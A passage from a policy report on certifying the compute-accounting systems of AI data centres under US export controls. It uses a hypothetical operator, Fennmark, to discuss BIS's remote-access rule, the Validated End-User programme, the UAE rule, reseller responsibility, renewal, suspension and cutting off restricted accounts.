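| Evidence for the supplier | The supplier can show that it looked into Fennmark's customers | Possible now |
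| Factor in the licence review | A good result makes approval more likely | Possible now |
| Release in stages | Each delivery depends on results from the last | Possible now, as a licence condition |
| Lighter reporting | Fennmark files fewer reports | Needs a rule change where a regulation sets the reports |
| Absolute precondition | Without a certificate, Fennmark gets no licence | Needs a new rule, and probably a statute for capacity in US data centres |

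### What a certificate could do under current rules

A certificate would at first be most useful to Fennmark's chip supplier, which has to find out who Fennmark's customers are before it ships. One assessment could serve several suppliers, which would otherwise each examine the same files. The certificate would also be better evidence than Fennmark's own signed statement. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns against relying on standard clauses and self-certifications. It cites a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million over violations it had "reason to know" about.

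The supplier may rely on the certificate and stop checking for red flags. If it reads in January that a Chinese group has bought one of Fennmark's largest customers, a certificate from November doesn't resolve that red flag. The certificate should state the dates and sites it covers and the highest level of access that restricted companies had, and the supplier should ask before each shipment what has changed.

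A certificate could also count in the licence review. BIS decides applications under section 744.24 case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question which factors BIS will consider. For Malaysia and the other four countries with a heightened risk of diversion, National Law Review reports that BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and the country's cooperation on enforcement. Most of these factors are outside an applicant's control. Until BIS says how it would weigh a certificate, an applicant can't tell whether a four-month assessment is worth paying for.

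Staged release suits large orders like Fennmark's 20 racks. The authority could approve all 20 in one licence but let the supplier ship the last 19 only after the assessor has reported on the first rack. Fennmark would avoid a second application, and its supplier could plan production. But the authority's leverage over Fennmark shrinks with each delivery, and after the last one it depends on whether Fennmark wants more chips later.

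Lighter reporting seems the worst of the five options, because the authority would rely on those reports to notice when a certified system had stopped working. Requiring fewer licence applications would be a better reward for certified developers.

### Making the certificate compulsory

Requiring a certificate before any licensed access is the simplest policy to explain but the hardest to introduce. The US defence department already requires a cybersecurity certificate for some contracts, but it spent years preparing the scheme. Under the November rule, a data centre that began a four-month assessment on the day the rule took effect would miss the deadline for licensing its existing services to restricted companies by about a month.

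Certification would also cost small developers more relative to what they spend on chips. No one has published a price for certifying a compute accounting system, so this example uses the $400,000 annual fee assumed earlier. A developer that rents 64 H100s all year at $2.50 an hour each spends about $1.4 million, and the fee would add 29% to that. Fennmark's 10,000 chips would rent for about $219 million a year at the same rate, and the fee would add 0.2%.

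The authority can exempt most small developers from certification without much risk. A company whose linked sites hold no more than 757 H100s in total can't give anyone access to more than 12 million TPP there, however bad its records are, and a chip count would be enough to establish that. The company would still need to know who owns its customers, because one of them might use more than half of the site. The authority should count chips across the whole corporate group, or a large developer could split itself into companies small enough to be exempt.

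A former congressman who voted in 1998 to control commercial satellites as munitions makes a broader objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He says foreign manufacturers responded to the controls by marketing satellites without American parts, and he expects buyers of AI chips to react the same way to new licensing and security requirements. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

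The Huawei figure is weak evidence that a buyer in Norway would change suppliers to avoid a records check, because US controls already restricted what Chinese buyers could get. The satellite history is more worrying, because those customers had alternatives. A certificate might make US chips easier to buy if it replaced several licence applications, but it would make them harder to buy if it were added to the existing requirements. For now, the authority should keep certification voluntary, use certificates to release large orders in stages, and consider making them compulsory for large sites once there are enough assessors.

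### Whether export law covers computing services

BIS can attach conditions to a chip it licenses for export, but it is less clear whether it can regulate the renting of chips already abroad. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

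In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China renting computing power and was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reads this as acknowledging that the chip rules did not then cover rented computing. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it more power over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS then issued a rule without one, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of that rule.

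BIS has a reasonable case for new exports, since export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use the goods. Its case is weaker for chips already in place. BIS treats a change of customers as a "transfer", but a court might disagree because the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company. BIS also says that its 2023 rule always covered some rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this claim retroactive and expresses clear doubt about it.

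A certificate requirement would be safest as a condition in the licence for new chips. Fennmark would accept the condition before delivery, and its duty to keep accounts would apply whether or not renting out a chip counts as an export. The authority could ask Fennmark to include its older chips in the same accounts, because an assessor can't balance a data centre's accounts if they leave out some of its chips.

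This wouldn't help with data centres inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is a much weaker measure than certified accounts. Congress would probably have to write any requirement for US cloud providers.

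### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

The United States briefly had a programme that examined data centres before they received controlled chips. Under the older Validated End-User (VEU) programme, BIS approved companies in China and India to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each export. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced that the programme would extend to data centres in other countries where advanced chips required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. An operator would go through one strict review and, if it was approved, suppliers could ship to it under a general authorisation.

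BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what applicants had to file. Besides details of ownership, security and staff access, a data centre had to provide:

- the controlled items it needed, and why
- its relationships with companies on US restricted lists, and with governments or militaries in embargoed countries
- a logging and monitoring plan
- a technology control plan describing how much compute each end use required
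- its process for managing tenants' identities and access, if it was a cloud provider
- an explanation of how its record-keeping system would support compliance

The original version also included a request for the names of the applicant's current and potential customers, unless a law prevented the applicant from giving them. An amendment in January 2025 limited that request to one class of applicant and added a question for the same class about how it could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

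Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each operator's application. The committee considered the operator's compliance record, its ability to guard against misuse of computing resources, and whether officials needed to visit before approval. The operator had to agree to later on-site reviews. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gives examples of conditions BIS might set, including a commitment not to provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

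Approved operators would then report every six months on their inventory, when each item arrived and who received it, how they were using their compute, and what each customer used it for. This is closer to compute accounting than anything in the November rule. But operators only had to describe how the compute was used. The regulation didn't require them to add up the chip-hours or compare them with capacity. Fennmark could have written "Heron Research: product search" and "Kestrel Data: analytics" without revealing that the two belonged to one group or that 5% of Fennmark's capacity was unexplained.

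The reports could also have reached BIS long after a breach. The one for January to June was due on 15 July, so BIS might not have read about a breach on 2 January until more than six months later. The reviewers, who were government officials, could visit and inspect records, but the regulation included no test for deciding whether those records were accurate.

It is unconfirmed whether BIS ever approved a data centre. BIS would have listed any approved site by name and location in a published supplement to the regulations.

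We can learn little about whether the programme worked from why it ended. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two authorisations in January 2025. A "universal" authorisation would have let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries. A "national" one would have covered specified locations up to a specified scale. When BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also removed the data-centre programme, but the general VEU programme continues.

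The 75% rule is a useful precedent for group-wide accounting. BIS measured the share in aggregate TPP across the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so an operator would have needed one register for the whole group. The programme lasted just over two years, and a developer that had designed its records around the application form would have gained little from that work. Fennmark's records should therefore be detailed enough to serve the next set of rules too.

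### When the data centre is in another country

Inspections abroad need the host government's consent. The VEU programme dealt with this by asking the applicant's government to give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A country may reasonably object to a foreign agency reading its companies' customer lists. Morgan Lewis also notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

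*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's November rule, says the agency may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats might gain entry for an inspector, but they are less likely to persuade local officials to volunteer what they know about who owns a customer.

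A better arrangement would let the host country approve the assessor and keep the detailed records. The US authority would receive the assessment result, the names of restricted companies and their total access, and could ask for a joint check of a sample. Some hosts already want similar information for themselves. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An assessor could compare those disclosures with a site's chip register. But a host government that profits from its data centres may choose a lenient assessor, so the US authority would need the right to reject that choice.

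### The United Arab Emirates rule

The United States now approves some chip buyers by name. A rule of July 2026 moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into a group of countries that BIS treats more favourably. Advanced chips going there still need a licence, unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a new list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives the entries:

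- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and Core42, two UAE companies, for 270 days

The approval of the two UAE companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). By then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. When BIS reviews applications from them and other private UAE companies, it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. Certified compute accounts would be good evidence of both.

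Being on the list doesn't exempt a company from end-use restrictions, including the new one on data centres, according to Legal 500's article on the November rule. G42's place on the list would not excuse it if it gave restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The exemption also requires every end user to be on the list, so it matters whether someone who only rents capacity counts as an end user.

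The list gives incumbents an advantage that has little to do with their records. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process for unlisted companies newly established but undefined. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) connects the approvals to a UAE commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, which a new company in Abu Dhabi can't offer even if its accounts are excellent.

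In the UAE, certification might help unknown companies compete with large ones, because published criteria would give them a definite standard to meet. Critics argue that certification would favour large companies, which can afford the staff it requires. It would help newcomers only if BIS applied the criteria to Microsoft and G42 as well. If only newcomers had to obtain a certificate, the requirement would add to the incumbents' advantage.

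Reporting duties for the Gulf are mostly not public. Morgan Lewis quotes the US administration as saying that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without listing them. Outsiders cannot tell whether any Gulf operator has to report chip-hours by customer or explain its unused capacity.

### Checking certificates for rented capacity

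A developer that rents chips could hold a certificate for its own records, and the cloud provider could check it before opening an account. Suppose Larkfield, the German firm that supplied a model to a retailer in Beijing, asks Fennmark for 900 H100s. Fennmark would:

1. look up Larkfield's certificate in a register that the licensing authority runs, since anyone can edit a PDF
2. confirm that the certificate names the right legal entity, covers rented capacity and hasn't expired
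3. set the account's limit in TPP, at the lowest figure that the contract, the certificate and any licence allow
4. have its scheduler query the register every day, and stop new jobs if the authority suspends the certificate

The certificate could determine whether Fennmark can take the order. At its last assessment, Fennmark had only 14 chips to spare under the balance test. If it can't tell how many of the 900 chips would serve the Beijing retailer, it has to count them all and apply for a licence. If Larkfield's certified records show that no more than ten would serve the retailer, the 14 might be enough. Errors in those records could use up the other four, so Fennmark should first lower the Shenzhen group's limit from 500 chips to 450, which would leave it 64 to spare.

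Even then, BIS might not accept the division and could count every chip that Larkfield rents. Fennmark should ask BIS before relying on Larkfield's figures.

#### Passing usage records upward

Fennmark can report the highest TPP each customer could use, the chip-hours each customer used, and any corrections. It can't see how Larkfield divided its chip-hours between models, so Larkfield has to report that. The two sets of records should agree on the total. If Fennmark billed Larkfield for 640,000 chip-hours and Larkfield's projects add up to 600,000, somebody has to explain the other 40,000, which is equivalent to about 56 chips running all month.

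Customers will worry about giving their plans to a cloud provider that may also be a competitor. A reseller has even more to lose by sharing its contracts with Fennmark, which could then approach its customers directly. The assessor could instead give each corporate group a single code for use at every reseller, and the authority would hold the key matching codes to groups. If Heron's group were G-17, Fennmark could add up all of G-17's chips without seeing the resellers' contracts.

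The codes have a legal drawback in the United States, where a chip supplier must be able to give BIS information about the ownership checks on Fennmark's customers. Fennmark may therefore need the names of restricted companies, even if it sees only codes for everyone else. It should keep those names from its sales staff.

#### Who answers for resold capacity

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to distinguish the contracting customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. A data centre that passes chips through a reseller remains responsible because it still possesses the hardware. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), whoever uses or transfers the chips for restricted access above the threshold must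 obtain the licence.

If a reseller secretly passes 800 of Fennmark's H100s to Heron, Fennmark is the obvious company for BIS to question. Whether Fennmark broke the law may depend on what it knew or should have known. A contract can require the reseller to cover Fennmark's losses, but it can't transfer Fennmark's legal duties.

A certificate scheme should make one company responsible for each level of the records. Fennmark would be responsible for recording how many chips each account could access, and the reseller for recording which customers were behind its account. A reseller without a certificate could still do business through sub-accounts that Fennmark checks. A company should not be able to lend its certificate to another, even one in the same group, unless the assessor has examined both.

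Chip suppliers may set stricter limits than the law does. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Such a policy gives data centres another reason to keep accurate totals, although Nvidia would have to choose among several ways of calculating half.

### Keeping the certificate after approval

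An accounting system will change after it is certified. The VEU rules treated statements in an application as continuing representations, so an operator had to report any material change promptly. Holders of the universal authorisation would also have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. Because "promptly" and "material" are open to interpretation, a certificate should list the main events to report and the deadline for each. Apart from the 60 days, the deadlines below are suggestions.

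| Event | What Fennmark must do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New site, or chips moving to another country | Give 60 days' notice | The assessor examines the site before it joins the certificate |
| New scheduler or counting rule | Give 30 days' notice | The assessor repeats the tests that the change affects |
| A customer gets a restricted parent | Report within one working day and apply the group limit at once | The authority decides whether Fennmark needs a licence |
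| The daily balance exceeds its alarm limit | Report within one working day | Fennmark has ten days to explain the gap |
| Major fault | Correct it within 60 days | The authority suspends further deliveries if it remains |
| Restricted access above the limit, or falsified records | Report at once and preserve the logs | Immediate suspension |

Fennmark would keep running a daily balance and would send the authority a monthly summary. The assessor would return once a year to repeat a random part of the tests, with a full reassessment every three years or after a large expansion. The authority should measure expansion in TPP. Fennmark's 20 new racks would increase its chip count by only 14% but its aggregate TPP by 49%, so a 25% trigger would catch the expansion only if it were based on TPP.

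#### Staffing

An agency with few staff could easily collect reports that nobody reads. Suppose 200 certified developers each send a monthly summary, and an official needs half a day to check one. Checking all 2,400 summaries would take 1,200 working days a year, which is the work of between five and six full-time staff. If software checked the arithmetic and referred one summary in 20 to an official, the officials' work would fall to 60 days a year.

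Visits are harder to automate. If the authority picked 10% of certified sites at random each year, each site would have only a 27% chance of a visit within three years. The authority should visit sites near their limits more often, and keep some random visits so that no site can be sure of avoiding one. An authority that can't manage even these visits should certify fewer developers, because certifying a developer and never checking it again may be more dangerous than granting a licence while acknowledging the uncertainty.

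#### Renewal when the authority is late

A developer shouldn't lose its certificate because an official is late processing its paperwork. Legal 500 notes a related gap in US rules, which don't make clear what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence under the November rule but does not receive one within the 90 days. The two UAE companies could face a similar problem in April.

One sensible rule would keep a certificate valid until the authority decided on renewal, provided the holder had applied at least four months before expiry. In the meantime, Fennmark could continue at its current level but could not receive more chips or raise any restricted customer's limit. Fennmark would therefore have no reason to delay the assessment, and the authority would not have to approve a weak system just to keep a working data centre open.

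#### Suspension and revocation

Approval under the VEU programme is not necessarily permanent. The rules allowed BIS to revise, suspend or revoke an authorisation "entirely or in part", and BIS published removals from the programme in December 2024 alongside its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

Partial suspension would be the most useful power at Fennmark. If the Shenzhen group exceeded its limit, the authority could freeze that group's accounts and stop deliveries of new racks, while Fennmark's researchers and other customers kept working. Fennmark would first have ten days to respond. If the authority suspects falsification, it should suspend before hearing Fennmark's response, because a warning would give staff time to alter anything the outside hashes don't protect.

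The certificate should be revoked if Fennmark falsifies records, refuses the assessor access, or lets the same critical fault happen twice. The authority would still have to decide what happens to the licence and the chips.

### Cutting off an account and recovering a chip

A cloud provider can stop a customer in minutes. Fennmark would block the account's logins, set its limit to zero and end its running jobs, after saving the logs and a copy of the customer's stored data for investigators. If it cut off the Shenzhen group's 500 H100s within an hour of an order, the group could use at most another 500 chip-hours.

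Suppose instead that the group had bought those 500 chips and kept them in its own building abroad. The authority would need the help of a foreign government, and perhaps a court, to recover them. If that took 180 days, the group could use another 2.16 million chip-hours, about a third of what Fennmark's large training run needed. It might also move the chips before anyone arrived.

The authority can still refuse the owner further exports, and US rules prohibit others from financing, storing or servicing a chip if they know that somebody exported it illegally or is about to misuse it. Morgan Lewis points out that this creates legal risk for lenders and other companies that don't think of themselves as exporters. An owner that couldn't get spare parts or repairs would gradually lose computing power. However, most of the chips could run for years, and a smuggler would look for repairers who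 don't check where chips came from or how they are used.

Cloud access is easier to stop only if the provider cooperates. The authority can't log in to Fennmark's scheduler, and an order to block Heron wouldn't work if Fennmark's managers were helping Heron. Revoking the certificate also wouldn't stop Fennmark from using its own chips, so a developer that owns its hardware needs a stricter assessment than one that rents from an independent provider. The authority should let an untested developer begin with rented capacity.

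The licence for any chips Fennmark buys should specify what happens if the company loses its certificate. A reasonable condition would require Fennmark to close all restricted accounts within a day, admit an outside monitor within a week, and either regain the certificate within six months or sell the licensed chips to a buyer the authority has approved. Fennmark could still refuse to comply, but its supplier, lenders and insurers would know the consequences from the start.
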